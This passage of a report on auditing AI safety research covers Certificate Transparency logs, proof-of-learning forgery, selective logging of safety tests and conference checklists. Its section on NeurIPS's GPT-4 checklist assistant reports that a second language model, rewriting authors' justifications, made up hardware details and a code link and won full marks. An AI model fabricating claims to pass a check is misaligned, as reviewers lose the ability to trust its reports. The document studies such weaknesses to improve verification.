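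Whether every major claim needs a hostile replication also depends on how often the results are wrong. In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, an undated plan for a team that would replicate safety papers, the author warns that computing alone could cost thousands of dollars even for a minimal replication, but expects most replications to find at most two extremely minor issues. When a commenter asked for an example of an important paper whose flaws went unnoticed long enough to waste other people's effort, the author offered one older paper on adversarial training, whose authors had since admitted that parts of the original write-up were misleading.

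If serious errors are that rare, a lottery makes more sense than replicating every claim. But the expectation is about papers written before any such rule, and by Campbell's argument, errors could become more common once grants depend on the results.

### Information hazards

Both proposals rightly avoid making researchers publish everything, but a mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken restriction. A committee that wrongly withholds a checkpoint can release it later, whereas an appeal cannot recover one that was wrongly released, because people will have copied it. ECAISA nonetheless makes release the default and has the committee justify restrictions. That may be fine for small models, but the default for the most capable ones should probably be to withhold them.

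Hashes make this less of a loss for transparency, because a team can publish a checkpoint's hash immediately and show the file to a reviewer later. *Training Witnesses* (2026) uses a fingerprint that should also let a verifier link checkpoints from between two recorded steps to the training record. But somebody has to store the files in the meantime, and each checkpoint may take up terabytes, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal for checking large training runs. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage needed by letting the scientist delete most checkpoints after each random draw. That works for verifying training, but an outsider could not later test a deleted checkpoint for dangerous behaviour.

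Secrecy logs may also reveal information that helps attackers. An attacker who reads that a team has withheld its biological-weapons prompts learns which model is worth probing. The added risk is probably small, since red-team papers already state their subject, but a committee might reasonably describe the withheld material in broader terms.

### Slower exploratory work

Researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, so a rule that makes them specify everything in advance could discourage the more interesting work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) want AI conferences to require preregistration. In *Reproducibility*, they cite a survey in which researchers reported that preregistration can lengthen projects and add stress, but still recommended it.

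The usual remedy is to regulate only the claims that come out of exploration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals encourage or require preregistration, and that authors who skip it present their results as exploratory. ECAISA places few requirements on exploratory work, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude it from the ledger. This answers most of the objection, because a doctoral student can still spend an afternoon on a strange answer without anyone's permission.

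It also creates a way to cheat. A team could train thirty models in private, run the safety tests on all of them and preregister a study of the one that passed. Every entry in the log would be accurate, but the chosen model may just have happened to do well on those particular prompts. Such selection would hardly matter for a claim that a model can prove theorems, because a model that proves them has that ability however the team chose it. The log starts after the choice and cannot reveal the selection, so a reviewer of a safety claim would again need prompts that the team has never seen.

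## Certificate Transparency: a public log that browsers enforce

When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The certificate is a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular website. Browsers trust hundreds of these authorities, and most can vouch for nearly any website. An attacker who gets a false certificate from just one of them can therefore pose as the bank, and for a long time the bank had no good way to find out.

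In June 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates in its name. Attackers used some of them to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran. In September the Dutch government took over DigiNotar's systems, and the company went bankrupt. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the hack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. The logs can't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but the website's owner can see it there and complain.

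Certificate authorities had little reason to expose their own mistakes, so browser makers gave them a reason by requiring certificates to be logged. Chrome began with extended validation certificates, for which the authority also checks the applicant's legal identity. Chrome required logging for any issued after 1 January 2015, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek. In 2017, Google announced that it would extend the rule to all certificates. Treitz (2026) found in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave all enforce logging.

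These browsers generally require signed receipts from at least two logs and reject a certificate that lacks them. Visitors then see an error instead of the website, and its owner complains to the certificate authority. This penalty is automatic, whereas a funding tie depends on a programme officer deciding to withhold the money.

### How the log works

The operator of a log hashes each certificate and combines the hashes into a Merkle tree, in which every hash above the bottom row is a hash of the two below it. With eight certificates the tree looks like this:

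```
                    root
              /              \
         H1234                H5678
        /     \              /     \
     H12       H34        H56       H78
     / \       / \        / \       / \
   H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6   H7   H8
```

H3 is the hash of the third certificate, H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined together, and so on up to the root. Changing one character in the third certificate changes H3, H34, H1234 and the root. The root therefore fixes the contents and order of all eight certificates. The operator periodically signs the current root to produce a signed tree head, and cannot later deny that the log was in that state.

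To prove that the log includes the third certificate, the operator supplies the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The person checking hashes the certificate to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, then with H12 to get H1234, and finally with H5678. If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million certificates needs about twenty.

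A second kind of proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose somebody saved the root when the log held six certificates. That old root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The operator now supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The first two should reproduce the old root, and all three should reproduce the new one. If they do, the operator has not altered, removed or reordered the first six certificates. Such a proof contains at most one hash more than the height of the tree, according to *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification for a second version of the system. Treitz knew of no browser or log that had adopted this version, but the first version uses the same kind of tree.

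An authority sends a preliminary copy of each certificate to several logs before issuing it. Each log returns a signed receipt that commits it to adding the certificate to its tree within a fixed time, typically 24 hours. The authority puts the receipts inside the final certificate, and the browser checks their signatures.

The browser doesn't check that certificates were added to the logs as promised, because querying a log about every certificate would slow browsing and reveal to the log's operator which websites a person visits. Programs called monitors do the checking instead. They download all new entries, verify that existing entries haven't been changed or removed, and look for certificates that a website's owner never requested.

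### The Symantec case

In September 2015 Google learned from the logs that Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, had prepared an extended validation certificate for google.com that nobody at Google had requested. Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates that its staff had issued for five organisations' domains without the owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's engineers then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec had made its first count with full access to its own records, but after another audit it announced 164 more certificates and 2,458 for domains that had never been registered, over a hundred times as many as it had first reported.

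Most of the 2,458 certificates look like careless testing rather than fraud, and industry rules had allowed test certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014. Symantec fired three employees. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, explain why its investigation had missed so many, and pay for an outside security audit.

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, posted another batch of suspicious certificates he had found in the logs. Wilson reproduced his findings in *Symantec*, a report on Mozilla's public bug tracker. Four of the certificates were for example.com, whose owner confirmed to Ayer that it had not authorised them. Others covered test.com, test1.com, test2.com and so on, domains with mostly unrelated owners, and gave the applicant's location as "1" or "Test". Symantec's written account, *Issue T*, counted roughly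 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities, including 127 of Symantec's own. CrossCert, a Korean partner that could approve certificates on Symantec's behalf, had issued all 127.

The investigation that followed was more damaging than the certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* records that CrossCert's employees had overridden compliance warnings in Symantec's software, and that Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides and relied instead on its partners' audits. CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, which Symantec did not notice until 2017. Another partner had used an unlicensed auditor before 2016. This was a fairly pure case of hollow compliance, since Symantec had been collecting its partners' audit reports without learning much about what they did.

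Symantec shut down the partner programme and promised to recheck more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert, along with any doubtful ones among 20,000 from its other partners. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Google's Chrome team wrote that the number of bad certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading", according to CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017). They disagreed partly over what to count. Investigators had confirmed 127 cases of misissuance, while the larger figure covers all certificates from partners whose checks nobody could vouch for, and many of those may have been issued properly.

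By the end of July 2017 the browser makers had agreed on a sanction. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) said that Chrome 66 would stop trusting certificates Symantec had issued before June 2016, when it had to start logging every certificate it issued. That release was due in April 2018. Chrome 70 would stop trusting the rest in October 2018, except a few issued by independent, audited organisations. Firefox planned a similar schedule. Symantec decided to sell the certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, rather than build new systems to the browsers' standards.

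Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned website owners that their sites would break if they didn't replace their Symantec certificates. Many did so while Chrome 70 was still in testing, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, and Chrome then extended its ban on those certificates to all users over several weeks.

Symantec's brands had issued about one in twelve of the web certificates then in use, and an immediate ban would have hurt Symantec's customers first. This helps to explain why the browsers took 21 months from Ayer's message to the final ban. A funder that wants to punish a large laboratory may face the same problem if smaller teams depend on the laboratory's models.

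The log allowed one outsider with no special access to find misconduct that years of audits had missed, but it was much less effective at deterring misconduct. CrossCert issued the certificates for example.com on 14 July 2016, six weeks after Google's logging requirement took effect, presumably not expecting anybody to look. The certificates were public for six months before Ayer reported them.

### Whether certificate authorities improved

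The best measurements come from Kumar, Wang and colleagues, in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*. They turned the technical standards for certificates into 220 automatic checks and ran these on 240 million certificates from public logs and internet scans.

| Year | Certificates issued | With errors | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
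| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

The share of faulty certificates fell by a factor of more than 500, but much of that drop came from growth in the total number of certificates. The total rose about 44-fold, mainly because a few large and careful authorities grew quickly. One of them, Let's Encrypt, issued 37 million certificates, and only 13 of those had errors. Even if the number of faulty certificates had stayed at its 2012 level, the share would have dropped to about 0.3%. There was also a real improvement, as the number of faulty certificates fell by a factor of 12.

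Logging can't explain most of that improvement either. The number of faulty certificates had already fallen by almost two-thirds by 2014, before Chrome required any logging. The later decline coincided with more logging, but also with free error-checking software and a wave of browser sanctions against other authorities. There was no comparison group of authorities that browsers left alone.

The checks also cover only a certificate's form, such as whether an authority filled in a field correctly. They can't show whether the authority confirmed that the applicant owned the website, which CrossCert failed to do. Form is still some evidence of conduct. Among authorities with more than 100,000 certificates, those with higher error rates were more likely to lose browsers' trust, with a correlation of 0.58 after grouping authorities by parent company. Kumar and colleagues saw a slight risk that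 authorities would learn to pass the checks while ignoring larger problems, but thought it unlikely, partly because so many authorities were still failing checks they could have run themselves.

Small authorities did much worse. Nearly half of all issuing organisations made errors in at least 10% of their certificates, and eighteen made errors in every one. Hardly anyone discussed the small authorities on the Mozilla mailing list for reporting such problems. Public records can also lead to false accusations. An early version of *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* listed seven authorities among the worst because of faults in the software, and a published correction later cleared them.

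### Logs that few people read

A website owner who wants to catch a false certificate quickly has to download entire logs and run a monitor around the clock. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) suggests that this burden led owners to hire outside monitoring services instead. But the system doesn't ensure that these services work properly. *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that if a monitor returns an incomplete list of an owner's certificates, a fraudulent one may go unnoticed. According to *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, researchers have found such gaps in five popular monitors.

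Even experts can miss unauthorised certificates in the logs. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, runs its own logs and sells a service that warns customers about such certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up websites. All twelve appeared in the logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and the company received too many alerts to review by hand and had not turned alerts on for all its domains. When outsiders reported the certificates in September 2025, Cloudflare's staff misfiled the first two reports.

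Fina said that the certificates were internal tests and that an employee had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them, and most major browsers did not trust Fina. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most programs that use its lookup service don't require logging, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs.

Attackers have more reason to use the logs. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency systems, anyone can search the logs for the names of newly launched services that may be vulnerable, which is faster than scanning the whole internet.

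A dishonest log operator could sign a receipt and never add the certificate, or show monitors a different version of the tree from the one everyone else sees. Treitz proved in a formal model that the basic system can identify the guilty party only if the log operators are honest. For users who opt in, Chrome now sends some receipts to a Google service that checks whether the certificates were added to the logs. Treitz found that this kind of auditing can remove the need to trust the logs, but that an academic proposal for users and monitors to compare tree heads cannot.

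### What a log would prove about a model

Laurie and colleagues note that the same method could log any kind of digital file. An AI safety log could therefore hold hashes of our team's safety contract, checkpoints and results. Navaie's code would similarly have researchers sign a list of file hashes. Suppose the team logs its contract on 1 March, the finished model on 1 April and the results on 1 May. A reviewer who later receives the three files can hash them and ask for proofs that the log includes those hashes. If everything matches, each file existed by its date and nobody has changed it since.

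This would stop the team from lowering the promised refusal rate after a bad result or substituting a safer checkpoint just before a spot audit. But the date shows only that the file existed by then, so the team could still run its 400 prompts in February, write a contract that the model was sure to pass, and log it on 1 March. A funder can prevent this by choosing some of the prompts after the team has logged the finished model.

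A hash also doesn't show that the test was any good, since the log will preserve the 400 prompts even if they are too easy.

The certificate system has two advantages that an AI log would lack. First, the offence is the false certificate itself, which Google can recognise in the log because it knows which certificates it requested for google.com. A log entry reporting that a model refused 396 of 400 prompts looks the same whether or not anybody ran the test, and usually only the team knows whether it did. Second, a certificate without a log receipt is useless for a public website. An unlogged model still works just as well, so only a funder, conference or regulator can attach consequences to not logging.

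### Proving how a model was trained

A hash also can't show that a checkpoint came from the training run the team described. Jia and colleagues proposed a way to show this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the team saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which examples it used between them. A verifier repeats the recorded steps from one checkpoint and sees whether the result is close to the next. The two will rarely be identical, because the processors introduce small random differences, so the verifier has to accept any result within a set distance.

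The method is useful only if forging a record takes at least as many resources as training the model honestly. Jia and colleagues tried several forgeries that gave the cheat no advantage, but had no formal proof of security. Later the same year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described attacks aimed at producing valid records with fewer resources than honest training. The attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) always produce a forgery that passes the original check. Forgery is possible partly because the check tolerates random differences, and a cheat can keep a forged record's discrepancies within that tolerance.

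*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery would give one model two valid records that name different training data, and a verifier could not tell which was real. In a safety log, a team that trained on dangerous virology papers could then present a record that leaves them out.

Researchers have since addressed some of these weaknesses. A 2023 protocol requires a fixed starting point for the model and a fixed order for the data, and tests whether the model has memorised the examples it was supposedly trained on. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the protocol's designers tested it against single attacks but not combinations of them. SciCheck, a 2026 system from Nguyen and colleagues, makes forgery harder because a cheater has to commit to the record before learning which segments the verifier will repeat.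 They tested it only on very small models.

### Runs left out of the log

Even a perfect proof of training covers only the run that the team chose to log. Suppose an unsafe model passes a safety test by luck 5% of the time. If a team makes twenty independent attempts, by training new versions or writing new sets of prompts, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one false pass. It can then log that pass and leave out the failures.

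How much a reader can learn from a logged pass depends on a number missing from the log. Suppose half of all teams train with a safe method and half with an unsafe one, models trained with the safe method pass 95% of the time, and teams log every pass they get.

| Tries, of which the team logs one | Chance that an unsafe method yields a pass | Chance that a logged pass comes from a safe method |
|---|---|---|
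| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |
| 45 | 90% | 53% |

With 45 hidden tries, a pass is almost no evidence, even though the file, the hash and the result are all genuine.

If the team had to log every attempt before starting it, a reader would see twenty contracts and one success, and could demand a stricter test. A test that an unsafe model passes only 0.25% of the time would keep the risk of at least one false pass in twenty attempts to about 5%. It is hard to get the team to log attempts it would rather leave out, a problem that clinical trial registries in medicine are also meant to address.

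A funder that pays for the computing can compare the bill with the training runs a team reports. If the team reports one $5,000 run and the bill is $100,000, the funder can ask about the other nineteen. This check would not catch a team that trained on its own machines, or one that trained a single model and tried it on twenty sets of prompts, which costs far less.

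## Checklists and impact statements at AI conferences

Some AI conferences have asked authors whether their papers state exactly how many training runs they carried out. Readers need that number to judge a result that a team may have picked from twenty attempts, but authors are free to answer no, and reviewers can rarely check the numbers they are given. Since 2019, organisers have asked questions like this about tens of thousands of papers. The answers give some idea of what researchers do when disclosure becomes part of submitting a paper.

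### Code and checklists at NeurIPS

Machine-learning researchers often struggle to reproduce each other's results, and in 2019 NeurIPS began a programme to address this. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes its three parts. The organisers expected accepted papers to come with code for any new algorithm, but did not require it. They invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers and publish reports. They also made all authors fill in a checklist, answering yes, no or not applicable to questions such as whether they had clearly defined their error bars.

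Authors did release more code:

| Conference | What the organisers told authors | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | They could upload code if they liked | No figure | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Code was strongly encouraged and would count in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Code was expected with the final version | 40% | 74.4% |

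A rise of at least 24 percentage points in a year is large for a policy without a penalty. However, Pineau and colleagues had no comparison group. Researchers may have been sharing more code anyway, and submissions grew by nearly 40% that year, so some of the authors were different people. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, can't serve as a comparison because its organisers had just introduced their own code policy. To isolate the effect, NeurIPS would have had to apply its policy to a random half of papers.

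The figures also count links, which may lead to code that doesn't run. Reviewers confirmed code for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it. Some of the rest may have had no link, and reviewers may have overlooked links in others.

Many reviewers didn't look at the code available to them. They reported 5,298 times that code was available, 2,255 times that they had looked at it, and 1,315 times that it had helped them. Still, in 3,881 answers, reviewers said they had no code but wished they did. About a third of reviewers found the checklist useful for judging a paper.

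On the checklist, authors said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics for 87% of submissions, yet for 36% they said that error bars did not apply to their results. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so theoretical work can't explain most of those answers. Some authors may have chosen "not applicable" to avoid disclosing that they had run an experiment only once.

Volunteers, many of them students doing a course project, signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about one in eight of those accepted. They chose which papers to reproduce. They started after NeurIPS had accepted the papers, so a failed reproduction could not keep a paper out. Pineau and colleagues chose not to calculate a success rate from the reports because most of the findings were too nuanced for a single score.

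Pineau and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to reproduce 255 papers, in which 63.5% succeeded. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors with sound results may have been more willing to help, but the gap suggests that a written record often leaves out things a stranger needs to know. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme itself improved the quality of papers.

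### The broader impact statement

NeurIPS 2020 required each paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering "both positive and negative outcomes" for society. The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical work could write that it didn't apply to them.

The organisers did not make clear whether a broader impact statement could get a paper rejected. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the organisers promised on one web page not to reject a paper "solely on the basis of the Broader Impact Statement". In the call for papers, however, they warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. An author who candidly described a serious misuse might therefore give a reviewer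 a reason to flag the paper, while one who wrote two bland sentences risked very little.

About 9% of submissions lacked an impact statement, which authors had to add if the paper was accepted. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 published papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and 10% of authors effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis, so the statement reflected real work, though OpenAI might have done that work without the rule.

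Theory researchers opted out most often, at 25%, but three quarters of them still wrote something even though they probably didn't have to. Statements also tended to emphasize positive impacts. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" in each statement, though they acknowledge that this is a crude measure.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements. The most common topic was the efficiency of the method, which authors discussed in 30% of them. They discussed bias in 24% and privacy in 19%. Some authors said their work had no negative effects, and others argued that existing technology already allowed the same misuse. In 24% of the statements, authors said who should deal with the problems, naming practitioners, companies and policymakers as well as researchers.

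There is little sign that the research changed. In a survey of 50 researchers, which both studies cite, the great majority had spent less than two hours on the statement. Some valued the chance to reflect, and 16% had asked for outside help. But the organisers had announced the rule when many projects were nearly finished, and Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors mostly described work they had already done. NeurIPS would have needed to keep the rule for several years to see whether it affected which projects people chose.

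The next year's organisers replaced the separate section with a checklist on responsible research, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. The checklist included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit, although everyone got an extra page. It could also be anywhere in the paper, so outsiders could no longer easily follow what authors were writing.

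The ethics reviews continued, and a 2021 test showed how much flagging depended on chance. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, in which a random tenth of submissions went to two separate committees. Among the 882 papers still under review when scores came out, one set of committees flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists. If either list was right, the other caught about one in seven problem papers, below the 20% chance of catching a faked report in the earlier worked example.

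The two committees also reached different decisions on 23% of the papers, and roughly half of the accepted list would have changed if NeurIPS had rerun the process. This weakens any incentive created by tying publication to compliance, because an author who expects chance to play such a large part in the decision has less reason to worry about a weak impact statement or a false checklist answer.

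### Ten thousand NLP checklists

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, introduced their own checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses from four conferences. Authors had to say whether their paper contained each piece of information on the checklist, but they did not have to include it. The conferences showed the answers to reviewers but not to the public.

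Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with the results of an earlier study, in which Smith, Dodge and three colleagues had checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference by hand. Reporting increased on eight of ten items, including running time, results on validation data, summary statistics and hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training).

Checkers assessed the 2018 papers, but authors assessed their own later papers, so some of the increase may be generous self-assessment. However, the 2018 sample contained only papers with experiments, to which more of the items apply, and this would make the increase look too small. Any effect the checklist had seems to have come early, because answers barely changed between the four conferences.

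Authors said they linked to their code in about 46% of submissions. Their comments make clear that some meant they would release it later, and the checklist data don't show whether they did. If authors overstated their code as often as at NeurIPS 2019, the real share was about 33%. Reviewers rated papers with code 0.3 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, but accepted them at almost the same rate as papers without it. At one NLP conference in 2022, organisers checked the code and awarded a badge, and 24% of papers took part.

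The clearest sign that some authors complied only on paper comes from the 664 submissions with a yes to every checklist question. Their acceptance rate was 3 to 10 percentage points below average at each of the four conferences, even though papers with more yes answers were generally more likely to be accepted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors ticked boxes just to get through the form, but they could not check this against the papers.

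Papers that collected new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than other papers. Reviewers more likely held the data itself against these papers than its disclosure, which came in answer to a question about how the data was collected. Reviewers could see in the paper that the data was new, and data work has less prestige in the field than building models. Even papers that described how they collected the data did worse than average.

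Measuring any penalty for disclosure itself would require comparing similar data papers that disclosed different amounts. The existing figures show that reviewers were fairly tolerant of nondisclosure. Nearly one in eleven papers with new data neither shared the data nor explained where it came from, and reviewers accepted 29% of these, compared with 39% of all papers.

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing authors' checklist answers so that readers could hold authors to them, and the organisers of the field's main conference planned to do so in 2023. This would make the checklist more like a public audit log. A reader who couldn't find promised code would at least have a public record of the promise.

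### An assistant that authors could fool

Reviewers have little time to compare fifteen checklist answers with a long paper, so a language model might do it for them. In 2024 NeurIPS tried a milder version, in which authors could upload a draft before the deadline and have OpenAI's GPT-4 compare each checklist answer with the text and suggest improvements. Only the authors saw the results. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 234 submissions received.

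The assistant recommended improvements on at least eight of the fifteen questions for every submission. It found fault so often that one can't use its verdicts to estimate how many authors had answered falsely. About 70% of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after the trial found the assistant useful. In the written comments, 20 of 52 complained of errors and 14 said it was too strict. It mistook one author's thought experiment for a real experiment and recommended adding details of the setup.

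In 40 cases, an author uploaded the same paper again after receiving the advice. In 39 of them, the author had rewritten at least one of the short justifications that accompany the checklist answers, and more than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. In the survey, 14 authors said they would improve their justifications, while six said they would add details about their experiments, data or computing. Much of the effort seems to have gone into the checklist rather than the paper.

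Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could raise the assistant's scores without changing their papers. They had another language model rewrite only the justifications, using the assistant's feedback, for up to three rounds. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

Some of the rewriting was fabrication. The second model described computer hardware the authors had never mentioned and made up a web address for their code. The assistant gave these answers full marks. It had the whole paper to compare them with, but it did not open links.

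GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably catch more of this. It could also download the code and try to run it. Authors would have better models too, but code that runs and gives the reported results is much harder to fake than a paragraph about code. A conference using AI as a checker should therefore have it examine the code and data, and give little weight to the author's explanation. The conference should also withhold the AI's feedback from authors until the decision, because the second model used that feedback to improve its answers.

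### What organisers enforce

In its 2024 template, NeurIPS warned authors that it would reject without review any paper that lacked the checklist. This is a real penalty, and it is easy to apply because anyone can see whether the checklist is there. Ordinary reviewers are left to judge whether the answers are true, and they may or may not check. Proposed questions about frontier safety claims would start under the same arrangement.

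The guidelines create some pressure to answer yes, since researchers submitting experimental papers learn that reviewers will look unfavourably on a "no" to the reproducibility question. For the limitations question, by contrast, the organisers told reviewers not to punish honesty. Despite this pressure, a fair number of researchers who used the assistant admitted that they had not released code or reported error bars. Many researchers will evidently answer a form truthfully when the penalty for doing so is small.

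A conference that rejects papers for a missing checklist but never checks the answers falls in the range from the earlier worked example where researchers lose by skipping the form but gain by faking it. The team in that example could falsely say it had reported all its test runs, and a reviewer would have only the paper to check this against. Medical journals that require trial registration at least give editors an earlier document to compare with the results.

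### Named authors and public submissions

In 2026, FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned text generated by language models. For 2027 it will allow such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility, according to Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*. The number of authors who disclose AI use will presumably jump, because disclosure under the old rule meant admitting a violation. That jump would not by itself show a change in how people write.

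STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further for its meeting in June 2027. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The committee feared a flood of mediocre submissions and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. It presents the new rules as experiments:

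- Authors submit under their own names, and the organisers post every submission publicly, including those they later reject.
- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes and appear in it.
- Authors must disclose any substantive use of AI.

STOC originally told authors to post their papers on a preprint server themselves. Publishing submissions is meant to deter people from sending in unfinished drafts. It also allows reviewers to use language models without breaching confidentiality.

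Some of these rules are easy to enforce. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video by 16 November 2026 counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely for a poor talk. Disclosure of AI use is much harder to check. STOC will not release the videos, so outsiders can't judge whether a paper's authors understand it.

Publishing names puts reputations at risk. This should matter most to established researchers, because their colleagues will notice a sloppy paper and future hiring committees may too. It should matter less to newcomers with no standing in the field, but the committee was particularly worried about authors who don't know the field's standards.

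The first figures on volume are not encouraging. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without limits. Its public list has 1,665. By comparison, submissions rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

The new rules didn't prevent a surge, but they may have made it smaller. The conferences differ in subject and timing, so we can't tell from them what would have happened at STOC without the rules. A limit of five papers per author also doesn't stop thousands of people from submitting one each. Authors will not hear the committee's decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the papers or talks are better.

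The video is probably the most interesting of these requirements, because a talk can give evidence of understanding that a form can't. An author who knows the work can record one in an afternoon, but an author who doesn't has to learn it or bluff for twenty minutes. However, authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, and someone who doesn't know the work could read from a script. A recording also can't show whether an author can answer questions, which was the committee's original worry. A short call would test that better. If the committee's 99 members divided the papers evenly and questioned each paper's authors for ten minutes, the calls would take each member less than three hours.

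## Stanford's ethics review as a condition of AI grants

Since 2020, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds research by Stanford University faculty, has withheld grants until the winners complete an Ethics and Society Review. They must therefore consider possible harms before the funded work begins, whereas researchers usually write a conference impact statement when the project is nearly over. The review is a condition of funding, but researchers meet it by discussing their plans and writing down what they intend to do. HAI does not appear to check later whether they did it.

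American universities have institutional review boards to protect people who take part in experiments. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Much AI research has no human subjects, so a team could develop a surveillance tool without anyone asking who might use it. The idea for the new review came from an email about a rejected grant. In the email, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that the boards considered risks to human subjects but not to human society.

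### From statement to grant

Applicants attach a one-page statement to their proposal. Stanford Ethics and Society Review's instructions, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggest that they describe each risk, give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and explain how their own design applies that principle. For example, a team developing an algorithm that senses people's well-being might worry that employers will use it to spy on staff. The team could propose the principle that people should control data about themselves, and commit to keeping all data on the user's device.

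HAI has usually judged proposals on merit first and sent the ethics panel only those it wanted to fund, which greatly reduces the panel's reading. According to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026), 272 teams recently competed for 29 small "seed" grants. If two panellists read each proposal, as in the first year, the panel would do 58 readings if it reviewed only the winners and 544 if it reviewed every applicant.

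The panellists come from fields including computer science, medicine and anthropology. They may clear a project with written comments or ask the researchers to respond. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* describes an exchange of one to two weeks, in which panellists can raise new risks, suggest collaborators and propose safeguards. Researchers add their replies and any new commitments to the original statement. The panel then makes a recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

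If the two sides can't agree, HAI's leaders decide, so the panel can delay a grant but cannot veto it. In the first year, HAI eventually funded every proposal the panel reviewed.

Researchers who let the panel use their statements as examples agreed to share them only within Stanford, so the statements are not a public audit log. The restriction probably encourages candour, since a researcher may not want to publish a description of how a dictator could use her software. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing her eventual paper with what she promised.

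### Why the designers chose the moment of funding

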